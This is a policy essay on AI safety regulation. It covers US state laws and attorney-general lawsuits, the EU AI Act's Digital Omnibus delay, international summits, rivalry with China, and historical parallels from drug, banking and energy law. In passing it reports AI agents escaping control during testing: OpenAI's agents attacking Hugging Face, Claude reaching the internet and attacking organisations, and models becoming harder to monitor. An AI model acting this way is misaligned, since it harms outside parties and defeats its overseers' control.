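The order of events also differed. Companies won their concessions in California before SB 53 became law, whereas Colorado's legislators passed a broad law and then left opponents nearly two years to attack it before it was due to take effect. The law never took effect, so it never gained the beneficiaries who, in Peters and Hogwood's account, defend existing policies. Its failure may be weak evidence about frontier-model laws, since it involved a different kind of risk and far more companies.

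### Attorneys general turn to older laws

State attorneys general can act without a new AI statute by using general laws on consumer protection, unfair business practices and public safety. Most are elected, which gives them a political reason to be visible. In June 2026 Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI, accusing the company and Sam Altman of hiding ChatGPT's dangers from the public, including children. His office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* describes the case as the first state suit against the company. By November at least eight states were suing over harms from the chatbot, such as dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide.

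The Hugging Face attack brought catastrophic risk into this work. On 4 August, MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reported that 15 attorneys general, led by Iowa Republican Brenna Bird, had told OpenAI's Sam Altman to keep all evidence about the attack.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further on 16 November and sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only days later, when Hugging Face told the company. The complaint argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had removed safeguards from the experimental models and tested them in an environment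 with known weaknesses. It also reveals that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it works and give up profits from the practices he calls unlawful. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). These replies are less relevant to whether OpenAI was careless in July than to whether it is worse than its competitors or has improved.

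The suit could fill part of the gap in SB 53, because a court can order a company to hand over documents about an incident it had no duty to report. This matters because Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. But the court must first accept that careless testing of software can be a public nuisance, and a decision could take years. Litigation also mostly addresses harm that has already happened. A public nuisance order might make OpenAI's next test safer, but it would bind only OpenAI, whereas SB 53 applies to all large developers.

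### Do different state laws harm companies or help Congress act?

Companies and the Trump administration argue that a patchwork of state laws wastes money and slows a strategically important industry. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, an alert from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), also describes SB 315 as part of an emerging patchwork. A developer might have to report the same incident to three states under different deadlines, hire an auditor for one of them, and follow separate rules on whistleblowers. Fifty states could produce many more variations, and small companies have fewer lawyers to deal with them. California's legislators accepted this argument on a smaller scale when they barred the state's cities and counties from regulating frontier models separately.

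The differences between the frontier laws seem to add little burden for companies so far. All three laws use the same revenue threshold for their heaviest duties, a company can publish one framework in every state, and it can meet all the reporting deadlines by meeting the shortest. SB 53 also allows the emergency office to accept reports under equivalent federal rules. The complaint about differing state laws is stronger for the far more numerous laws on chatbots, hiring and automated decisions, which vary more and affect many more businesses.

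Defenders of state laws reply that these laws also push Congress to act, since a company that dislikes following three sets of state rules has a reason to ask for a single federal set. Consistent with this, OpenAI was supporting both state safety legislation and a national law in September 2026. The June draft in the House shows the bargaining value of state laws more clearly, because its sponsors offered federal audits to win support for a freeze on state rules. If the states had passed nothing, the industry would have had much less reason to accept new federal duties in exchange for preemption.

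That pressure could also produce a weak federal law that companies want mainly because it would override stronger state laws. The pressure may also fade as states copy one another. Dougherty (2026) reports that legislators estimate California, New York and Illinois account for about 40 percent of the American AI market, and describes their laws as a "state-driven national standard". Companies that can accept that standard have less need for a federal one, so the states may put the most pressure on Congress when the next law requires something the first three do not.

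## Do economic ambitions and rivalry with China weaken AI rules?

State legislators mostly had to answer companies and the White House. National governments also face a broader objection, that safety rules slow economic growth and hand the lead in AI to a rival. Trump gave America's lead over China as his reason for cancelling the May 2026 order, and Speaker Johnson warned in September that a moratorium would throw that lead away. The objection combines four claims:

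1. Safety rules noticeably slow the development or use of AI.
2. The delay costs a country a lot of growth or military strength.
3. A rival is close behind and would not slow down too.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the disasters the rules might prevent.

These claims can be true of one rule and false of another. A ban on training larger models would slow development, but a duty to publish a safety plan takes a large developer a little staff time. People also disagree about the last claim for non-economic reasons. Anyone who expects uncontrolled AI to kill everyone will not care much which country builds it.

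The European Union is the best place to examine the economic claims because it passed the broadest AI law and then postponed much of it.

### How Europe came to delay its AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and puts heavy duties on "high-risk" AI, such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan (European Commission, *AI Act*). Member states and Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPTs, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a research briefing updated in October 2026. This chapter matters most for catastrophic risk because it requires developers of the most capable models to test them and protect them from theft, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and report serious incidents.

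France was among the countries that nearly blocked the EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models. Kraus recounts that France had first proposed covering these models, but 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in arguing for self-regulation. In between, the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and Macron's former digital minister, warned that the Act "could kill Mistral". The French government seems to have changed its mind once it had a promising AI company to protect.

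The Act became law in August 2024, with start dates spread over three years. In September Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published *The future of European competitiveness*, a report for the Commission. He blamed much of Europe's productivity gap with the United States on its weak technology sector, and criticised the burden of digital rules. EU leaders soon took up the theme. According to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release from the EU's member governments, they called for a "simplification revolution" in November 2024, and from February 2025 the Commission proposed ten packages to simplify laws on everything from farming to chemicals.

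*Navigating the new reality of international AI policy*, an Atlantic Council commentary (Fuelle and Lang, 2025), lists 44 European chief executives among those asking for a delay to the EU's AI Act. Sweden's prime minister also wanted a pause. The Trump administration lobbied against the Act, and Trump had already threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules hurt American companies.

Companies also complained that the standards meant to help them comply were late. The EU normally supplements a product law with harmonised standards, detailed technical specifications that a company can follow to be presumed compliant. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to deliver these by April 2025, but they missed that deadline and a second one in August. The first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026. Without standards, a hospital supplier or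 a recruitment firm would have had to guess what regulators wanted. Many member states had also not yet set up their regulators.

### What did the Digital Omnibus change?

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. Negotiators expected to agree in late April 2026 but reached a deal on 7 May. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes the delay to disputes over products already covered by EU safety laws. Parliament approved the deal in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The changes took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started.

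The table is based on the European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent website's comparison of the old and new texts.

| Part of the Act | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | Applied from August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | Rules start August 2026 | December 2027 |
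| High-risk AI inside regulated products | Rules start August 2027 | August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | Directly under the Act | Under machinery law, with equivalent rules due by August 2028 |
| AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient | Might count as high-risk | Does not count, unless its failure would endanger people |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take measures to support it |
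| Marking of AI-generated content by existing systems | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| AI that makes sexual images of children, or of real people without consent | No specific ban | Banned from December 2026 |

Some effects of the delay will outlast it. If a high-risk system is already on sale when its rules take effect, the maker can keep selling it without complying until they significantly change the design. Companies that make hiring or credit software therefore have 16 extra months to launch products that may escape the rules for years.

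The amending law attributes the delay to missing standards and regulators. Legislators could have dealt with that by moving only the dates, but they also took machinery out of the Act's direct reach and narrowed what counts as high-risk. Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot minister who spoke for the member governments, called the result a step towards "a more competitive European Union". Economic ambition evidently influenced the content as well as the timetable. But it did not decide everything. The same legislators banned "nudification" apps after a scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI.

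Some critics think the EU should have loosened the AI Act further. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the requirements for high-risk systems are still too demanding. On that view, companies have more time to comply but will eventually face the same burden.

Europe's experience is weak evidence that safety rules hold back growth. The high-risk duties have never applied, so complying with them cannot have caused Europe's weakness in AI. Companies may have invested less because they expected the duties, but Draghi traced the technology gap to the early internet, decades before the Act. The episode better supports a narrower complaint, that a government raises costs for everyone, including companies that want to comply, when it sets a legal deadline before writing the technical instructions.

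### The duties that survived

Legislators left the duties on general-purpose models alone, although these fall most heavily on the American companies that Trump wanted to protect. One likely reason is that the duties burden few European businesses. The number of businesses affected may also explain why California's frontier law lasted and Colorado's broader one did not. Model developers also had less reason to complain about missing standards, because the Commission had given them a code of practice to follow. According to the European Parliament briefing, the code is legally weaker than a standard because following it does not create a presumption of compliance.

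Enforcement began on schedule on 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine its developer up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with €20 billion in revenue, 3 percent would be €600 million, whereas the maximum fine for a first violation in California or New York is $1 million. The Omnibus also strengthened the Commission's AI Office, which now supervises many products that developers build on their own models, such as chatbots.

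The AI Office sent its first formal questions to model developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about break-ins by their agents. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the inquiry as the first real test of the EU's AI law. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

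By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the investigations could open that month or in January. Officially, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

The legal outcome is uncertain because the Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disputed the Act's reach as soon as the inquiries became known. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their research. If that argument fails, Europe's law will have much the same gap as California's.

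In an open letter that Uuk summarises, civil society groups ask the Commission to use all its powers by following its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also want the EU to learn how to check developers' claims about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties now rely on developers' own declarations. Under the amending law, the Commission is to give the AI Office enough money and expert staff, but the law does not specify how much.

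### From safety to opportunity at the summits

Governments' priorities changed similarly at international meetings. The summits at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in May 2024 were about safety, and in Seoul 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. France called its February 2025 summit in Paris the "AI Action Summit". President Macron declared "a time for innovation and acceleration", and the summit ended with investment pledges worth more than €100 billion.

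Vice President Vance put the new message most bluntly. He dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and told the Paris summit that restricting AI would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". The United States and Britain then declined to sign the closing statement, which called for inclusive and sustainable AI, though China did sign.

The United States and Britain refused for different reasons. The Trump administration disliked foreign regulation and what it saw as ideological bias in AI policy. The British government said the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Its refusal is therefore poor evidence that it had stopped worrying about dangerous models, and it kept paying for the world's best-funded government testers.

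Kraus finds the same shift at other meetings. In 2023 the G7, a group of rich democracies, wrote a code of conduct that asked developers to test for biological threats and self-replicating models. The G7's 2025 statement on AI and prosperity did not contain the word "safety". In its 2025 plan for new technologies, NATO accepted some risks in order to win an "adoption race".

Trump is only part of the explanation. France began planning its summit, and turned against rules for general-purpose models, well before he won the 2024 election. By early 2025, AI companies were also earning enough to make the promised growth seem real. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model good enough to cause record losses in the shares of the American chipmaker Nvidia. An influential Trump donor called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment".

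India held the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and named it the "AI Impact Summit". Fuelle and Lang had hoped that governments would use it to cooperate on testing. They argued that testing also helps growth, because businesses want certainty and are slow to adopt technology they don't trust. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that rules always reduce AI use, but it applies best to faults that customers notice, such as a chatbot's wrong answers. A bank, for example, has little commercial reason to care whether its supplier's next model could escape from a laboratory.

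### A partial return in November 2026

After the summer's break-ins, governments began discussing safety together again. On 9 November Macron launched the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Six countries signed it, including France and Canada. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, whose interests had helped turn France against the AI Act.

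Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the signatories promised shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call was too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The Call's promises are more specific than the Bletchley declaration's, but far more governments endorsed Bletchley, including the United States and China. An alert system that leaves out Google and every Chinese developer could easily miss the next serious incident. The signatories still want economic growth. The version on Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), describes AI as an unprecedented driver of economic progress and presents safety as the foundation for wider use.

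Other leaders made larger proposals that month:

- António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on 23 November for a global framework within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).
- Britain wants to take international standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).
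- Canada proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI.
- The EU renewed its push for a global pact. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that Brussels hoped Trump's defeat in the midterms would make agreement easier.

The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, argued that incidents like the Hugging Face attack often cross borders and would probably happen again. Governments therefore have a stronger reason to cooperate than in 2023, when they were mostly responding to forecasts. But so far the proposals have produced only attention and commitments. Guterres cannot make any country adopt a framework, and Trump can refuse to join one until January 2029, whatever Congress thinks.

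### How strong is the China argument?

Whether China would overtake a more cautious America depends on how far ahead America is and how long caution would delay it. The best Chinese models whose weights anyone can download are some months behind the best American ones. China is much further behind in computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. This compares only two sites, but it suggests that China would struggle to move far ahead quickly.

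Because the United States leads China by several months, competition with China is a strong argument against a long American pause that China did not join. It is a much weaker argument against a 30-day test before release, and weaker still against incident reports, which need not delay a model. Most of the bills before Congress contain lighter requirements like these.

Some rules might even protect America's lead. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an "industrial scale". Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed American official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is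 right, delaying a model's general release by a few weeks would also delay when competitors could start copying it.

#### Does China regulate AI?

The Chinese government has regulated AI more than the American one in some ways, which undercuts another of the argument's assumptions, that China will not restrain its own companies. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to assess their security and register them with regulators. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated content.

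These rules mostly control what people can read and say. They show that Beijing will burden its AI industry for political reasons, which contradicts the view that China is a rival with no rules. But they are not evidence that Beijing would hold back a model for fear that it might escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon.

In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). But the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and does not cover foreigners who use a model through a website. Those are two of the easiest ways for a criminal abroad to access a Chinese model, so the controls look better suited to protecting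 China's industry than to preventing a catastrophe.

#### Could the two governments agree on limits?

If the United States and China slowed down together, neither would fall behind the other, and much of the argument that AI rules would let China get ahead would no longer apply. There is a small precedent for such cooperation. Kraus notes that Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to limit the role of AI in decisions about nuclear weapons, and that their officials met in Geneva to discuss AI.

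American and Chinese officials talked about AI again in July 2026. Reuters reports that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. The two governments can therefore still discuss AI, but their dispute over distillation was about one side copying the other's products. An agreement on dangerous models would also require each side to check what the other was training, which is harder than promising to keep humans in control of nuclear launches.

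American politicians who say China will never agree to limit frontier models have not tested that claim in any publicly known recent negotiations. Their opponents cannot point to a Chinese offer of such limits either. The lack of an agreement is a reason to avoid very long unilateral pauses, but not to reject the many rules that would delay AI development by only days or weeks.

### Rivalry can also produce controls

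Fear of China has pushed American governments towards intervention as well as away from it. Biden and Trump both restricted exports of advanced chips. Trump's officials also used export law against Anthropic's models in June 2026. In November, the Republican chairs of two House committees proposed barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) in The Record.

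Republicans who oppose safety regulation can support chip controls and tighter security for AI models because the burden appears to fall on an adversary. These measures can also reduce catastrophic risk. Better security makes it harder for anyone, including terrorists, to steal a dangerous model, and chip controls may extend America's lead. A government with a longer lead has more time for testing.

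A lead helps safety only if the country that holds it is willing to use some of it for safety. An official who won't give up even a month of the lead would refuse whether it was two months or two years. Export controls also govern who can use a model, not how it behaves. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from an American company's test environment, so restrictions on Chinese customers would not have stopped them.

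Controls can also make cooperation harder. Chinese officials who see American policy as an attempt to keep their country weak have reason to suspect that a safety agreement has the same purpose. Secrecy adds to the problem, because a government cannot easily use classified evidence about dangerous models to persuade a rival.

### What happens if the AI boom ends?

Governments also hesitate to regulate because AI investment has become important to their economies. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised Barack Obama, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. The figure exaggerates what the country would have lost without AI, because American companies imported much of the equipment and other businesses would have had cheaper credit and electricity if AI companies had needed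 less. Still, a president who wanted good growth figures had a strong reason to keep the investment going.

Share prices create a similar pressure, since savers notice when their pensions lose value. This pressure increased in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November, two days after the midterms, the Nasdaq Composite, which is dominated by technology companies, fell by 5.5 percent. The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) reported that this left the index about 12 percent below its October record. The PHLX index of chipmakers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, and technology shares fell again on 4 December.

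*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) attributes the November fall in tech stocks to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory would slow data-centre construction. Only the last worry is political, and it is more about construction than safety tests. The doubts about returns had some basis, since the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37 percent in McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*. But opponents of regulation can now say that the mere prospect of it helped destroy savings, and legislators cannot easily prove them wrong.

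A full crash could weaken the will to regulate. Ministers would be desperate for growth and might offer AI companies looser rules along with tax breaks. Voters who had lost jobs would want help with that first. Many people might conclude that AI had been mostly hype and stop worrying about what it could do. That would be a mistake, because models that had already been trained would keep their dangerous abilities even if their developers' share prices fell. Struggling developers might also cut their safety teams or release products sooner to bring in money.

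A crash could also help supporters of AI rules. AI companies and their investors would have less money for super PACs, and politicians would be less afraid of offending an industry that was no longer driving economic growth. Investors who had lost their savings might want to know what executives had hidden from them. Slower construction of data centres would probably delay more powerful models, giving legislators and standards bodies time to catch up. People would be more likely to blame the companies than the regulators if the crash followed a serious AI incident, but if it came after a strict new law, opponents could easily blame the law.

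The fall in November was too small and too recent to show which effects would be stronger. So far it has not visibly discouraged the sponsors of safety legislation in Congress. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer published their outline two weeks after the worst day.

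## What made safety rules last or lapse in other fields?

Congress has never passed a law on catastrophic AI risk, so nobody can observe how long one would last. But legislators have long dealt with other hazards, and political scientists have used that history to study when a disaster leads to a law and when the law outlasts public attention to the disaster.

### When do disasters lead to law?

Scholars often explain regulation as elected officials' response to public anger over a tragedy, an explanation that *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), a study of American drug law, calls "commonplace". This explanation is easy to believe because people remember the disasters that led to laws and forget those that didn't.

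Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Organised groups of geologists and engineers used each large earthquake to argue for research and stronger buildings. Hurricanes had no comparable group of advocates, so Congress mostly discussed relief money after them. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, defenders of nuclear power were as well organised as its opponents, and their dispute produced no major new statute.

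Oil spills are the clearest example of how a disaster can end a stalemate. Congress had argued over spill liability for roughly 15 years when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in March 1989. A central dispute was whether federal law should override stricter state laws, which has also divided Congress over AI. Draft bills and environmental groups were ready, and Congress unanimously passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, leaving the states' laws in force.

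*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) adds that interest groups often try to expand or contain an issue after such an event. OpenAI may have been trying to contain the issue when it made a narrowly worded request to extend California's reporting law after the Hugging Face attack. Four hazards are too few to separate the effect of organised advocates from that of each disaster's severity or visibility. Still, the hurricanes are good evidence that damage alone does not produce prevention.

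### When do laws last?

Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* follows American reforms after Congress passed them, including changes to taxes, farm subsidies, airlines, pollution control and government purchasing. These reforms were meant to help the general public, so they seldom had a powerful group behind them. Kelman's *How to sustain reforms* (2008) notes that most of them decayed, often because later policies undermined them while the original law remained in force. Kelman, who had led the purchasing reforms, accepted Patashnik's mixed verdict on them.

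Airline deregulation lasted. In 1978 Congress removed controls on competition and arranged to abolish the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that had protected the old airlines. New airlines started up, companies redesigned their routes, and some that had depended on the old rules went bankrupt. Soon few people had both the power and a reason to bring the old system back. By contrast, the Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed many loopholes but left in place the procedures and lobbyists that had produced them, and Congress gradually opened new ones.

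Patashnik attributes the difference to policy feedback, in which a law lasts if it gives people a stake in keeping it, leads companies to make investments they cannot easily undo, and weakens the institutions its opponents rely on. Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, add that benefits may arrive too late or be spread too thinly for anyone to defend them, and that opponents who lose a narrow vote have reason to keep fighting. Laws passed by wide majorities can also be repealed. In 1988 Congress voted overwhelmingly to expand Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, but it repealed the law about a year later, after opponents falsely claimed that every beneficiary would have to pay an extra $800.

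Patashnik told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that programmes are most vulnerable in their first decade, when each year they have about a 1 percent chance of being ended and a 4 to 5 percent chance of being either ended or changed in form. He also cited research showing that Congress is more likely to repeal a law that only one party supported. The termination rate comes from spending programmes, so it may not apply to safety rules, which give most people no visible benefit.

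Patashnik and Zelizer argue that laws with thinly spread benefits can survive when they pay service providers, who then have a reason to defend them. The outside auditors that Illinois will require could become such a group for AI.

Three histories test these explanations.

| | Drug safety | Bank safety | Clean-energy subsidies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Poisonings in 1937; birth defects, mostly abroad, by 1962 | Financial crisis of 2008 | No sudden event; narrow Democratic control of Congress |
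| Ready proposal | Bills from 1933 and 1961 | Plan for a consumer agency from 2007; little else | Tax credits in use since 1992 |
| Who gained | Patients, and later drug companies | Anyone whom a future crisis would hurt | Manufacturers, energy developers, buyers of electric cars |
| Who enforced it | One specialist agency | Several agencies with overlapping duties | The tax authorities |
| What weakened it | Reliance on industry fees; staff cuts in 2025 | Bank lobbying; fading memory of the crisis | One-party support; Republicans' need to pay for tax cuts |

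### Drug rules that grew

Before 1938, American drug companies did not have to test their products. A bill to replace the weak law of 1906 stalled in Congress for five years, according to *Part II*, a chapter of the Food and Drug Administration's official history. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved sulfanilamide, an anti-infective drug, in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, then sent out 633 shipments, according to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981). More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats.

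Selling the poison was legal, and the FDA could seize it only because the company had called it an "elixir", a word that implied it contained alcohol. Ballentine writes that officials would have had no power to recover it if the label had said "solution". Almost all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists joined the search, and they got back all but about six of the 240 gallons.

President Roosevelt signed the new law in June 1938, eight months after the deaths became known. Most of it had been ready for years, but in response to the poisonings legislators added its most important part, which required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. The agency's head, Walter Campbell, had helped by publicly complaining that he had to act on a "technical and trivial charge". Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of a history of the FDA, reports that FDA officials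 worked to exploit such opportunities to expand their influence. A committed agency can thus be one of the organised advocates that Birkland found important.

The second expansion began with a campaign about drug prices. Senator Estes Kefauver started hearings on the industry in 1959 and introduced a bill in 1961, but the industry, the American Medical Association and even members of his own party opposed it. Meanwhile, Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because the company's evidence was poor. In late 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. The FDA's historian, John Swann, estimates in the agency's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* that it caused 8,000 to 10,000 cases worldwide. The company had given the drug to more than 1,000 doctors for testing, and some of the 17 cases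 in the United States were among their patients.

The American press barely covered thalidomide until July 1962, when Kefauver and his staff leaked Kelsey's story to the Washington Post. Congress passed his bill unanimously on 2 October, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. Its main new requirement was that companies prove their drugs worked, which had little to do with thalidomide, an effective but dangerous sedative. The scandal determined when the law passed, but much of its content came from an earlier proposal. Kefauver had also wanted to lower prices by changing patent law, but he did not get those changes.

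The first law also made the second more likely. Kelsey became a heroine for refusing an application that the 1938 law required, and without that requirement Americans would probably have had a disaster of their own.

Since 1992, Congress has let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs, which gives the drug industry a reason to support its regulator. RAPS, an association for regulatory specialists, reports that such fees now provide about half of the agency's budget. Congress must renew the drug fees every five years and has often treated this as "must pass" legislation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs*. Companies lobby for renewal because they cannot sell a new drug until the FDA reviews it. BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association, warns that losing the fees would delay new medicines.

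But an agency that depends on industry's money must negotiate with industry. Hayes (2025), in *Yale experts urge reforming*, reports that industry fees paid for 69 percent of the FDA's 2024 budget for small-molecule drugs, which include most pills. The current drug-fee programme expires in September 2027. In renewal talks, companies questioned why the agency had spent more of their fees on pay in a year when it cut staff (Eglovitch (2026), in *PDUFA VIII*). So a president can still weaken the FDA without changing any drug law.

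### Bank rules that Congress loosened

President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, 22 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. In 2007, Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed an agency to protect borrowers, so Congress already had a plan for that part of the law. For much of the rest, Congress set broad aims and told regulators to write the rules. Patashnik and Zelizer report that by September 2013, regulators had missed 61 percent of the 280 deadlines that had passed. In one quarter of 2011, 488 companies and other groups reported lobbying on the law, and each unfinished rule gave them another chance to weaken it.

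In 2013 Patashnik and Zelizer asked whether people would still want the Dodd-Frank rules if the stock market was booming in ten years. In May 2018 President Trump signed a law that raised the threshold at which banks automatically faced the stricter rules from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Seventeen members of the Senate Democratic caucus voted for it, many of them from states where smaller banks had complained about costs. The strictest rules for the largest banks survived, and the Senate ignored a much broader repeal that the House had passed. The result was close to the "diluted financial reform law" that Patashnik and Zelizer had said the industry wanted.

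The change shows a weakness of laws that apply above a threshold, because legislators can exempt dozens of companies by raising one number. California's legislators did something similar when they raised SB 53's revenue threshold.

Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets, and its chief executive had lobbied to raise the asset threshold for stricter rules. It failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew $42 billion, and two other large banks failed within two months. The Federal Reserve's review mainly blamed the bank's managers, along with supervisors who had noticed problems but not forced the bank to fix them. It also found that weaker rules and milder supervision after 2018 had contributed. This is good evidence that the rollback made failure more likely, but it doesn't show that the old rules would have prevented it.

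The old threshold was not restored after the bank failures. Regulators proposed higher capital requirements in July 2023, and banks campaigned against them. In September 2024, a senior Federal Reserve official announced plans to cut the increase for the largest banks by about half. One likely reason is that the government had protected all the depositors at the first two banks, so few voters lost anything. An effective rescue can reduce the alarm that might otherwise lead to reform.

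Congress tried to protect the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau by funding it through the Federal Reserve instead of yearly spending bills. This worked for more than a decade. But in 2025 the agency's acting head, a Trump appointee, ordered staff to stop nearly all their work, and Congress cut the limit on its funding by almost half.

### Subsidies that local factories could not save

The Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 is the hardest case for a simple theory of policy feedback. No disaster prompted the act, which offered large tax credits for wind and solar power, electric cars, batteries and the factories that make them. Democrats controlled both chambers by tiny margins and needed the vote of Senator Joe Manchin of coal-producing West Virginia. During the negotiations, Patashnik pointed out that utilities with coal plants were the main opponents of another plan, which would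 have penalised companies slow to adopt clean power. Democrats dropped that plan and kept the tax credits, which companies already knew how to use.

Many supporters expected the money to protect the law. By several counts, roughly three quarters of the private investment announced after it passed was going to districts with Republican representatives. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter supporting the energy credits. But that July, the House voted 218 to 214 for a bill that cut the credits. Only two Republicans voted against it, so at least 19 of the 21 who signed the letter supported the bill. If two of them had switched sides, it would have failed.

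The main reason these members voted for the bill may be that it also extended Trump's 2017 tax cuts, which were about to expire, and ending clean-energy credits helped pay for them. A member who voted no would have risked the president's anger and a tax increase for constituents. The benefits of the 2022 law were also less secure than the investment figures suggested, since many of the factories were unfinished, and a worker hired at one might not have known that a tax credit had paid for part of it. The law was less than three years old and had passed without a single Republican vote, two of the warning signs in Patashnik's research.

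There was some feedback. Congress ended the credit for buyers of electric cars within three months and gave wind and solar developers tight deadlines, but it kept credits for nuclear, geothermal and battery projects for longer. Some of these had Republican champions and could fit the party's aim of producing more energy at home. So companies' investments may help protect a law when they fit the new majority's beliefs, but they are a poor substitute for support from both parties.

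This is discouraging for AI rules because a safety test gives members of Congress even less to defend than a half-built battery factory. But repealing a test would save little money, so legislators looking to fund tax cuts would have little reason to target it.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI changes much faster than the things these laws covered. An approved drug remains the same molecule for decades, but AI developers release new models every few months, and users can connect those models to new tools after release. If officials took as long to write an AI standard as the bank rules took, nobody might still be using the models it covered by the time it was finished. Europe's first technical standard for its AI Act arrived more than three years after the Commission asked for it.

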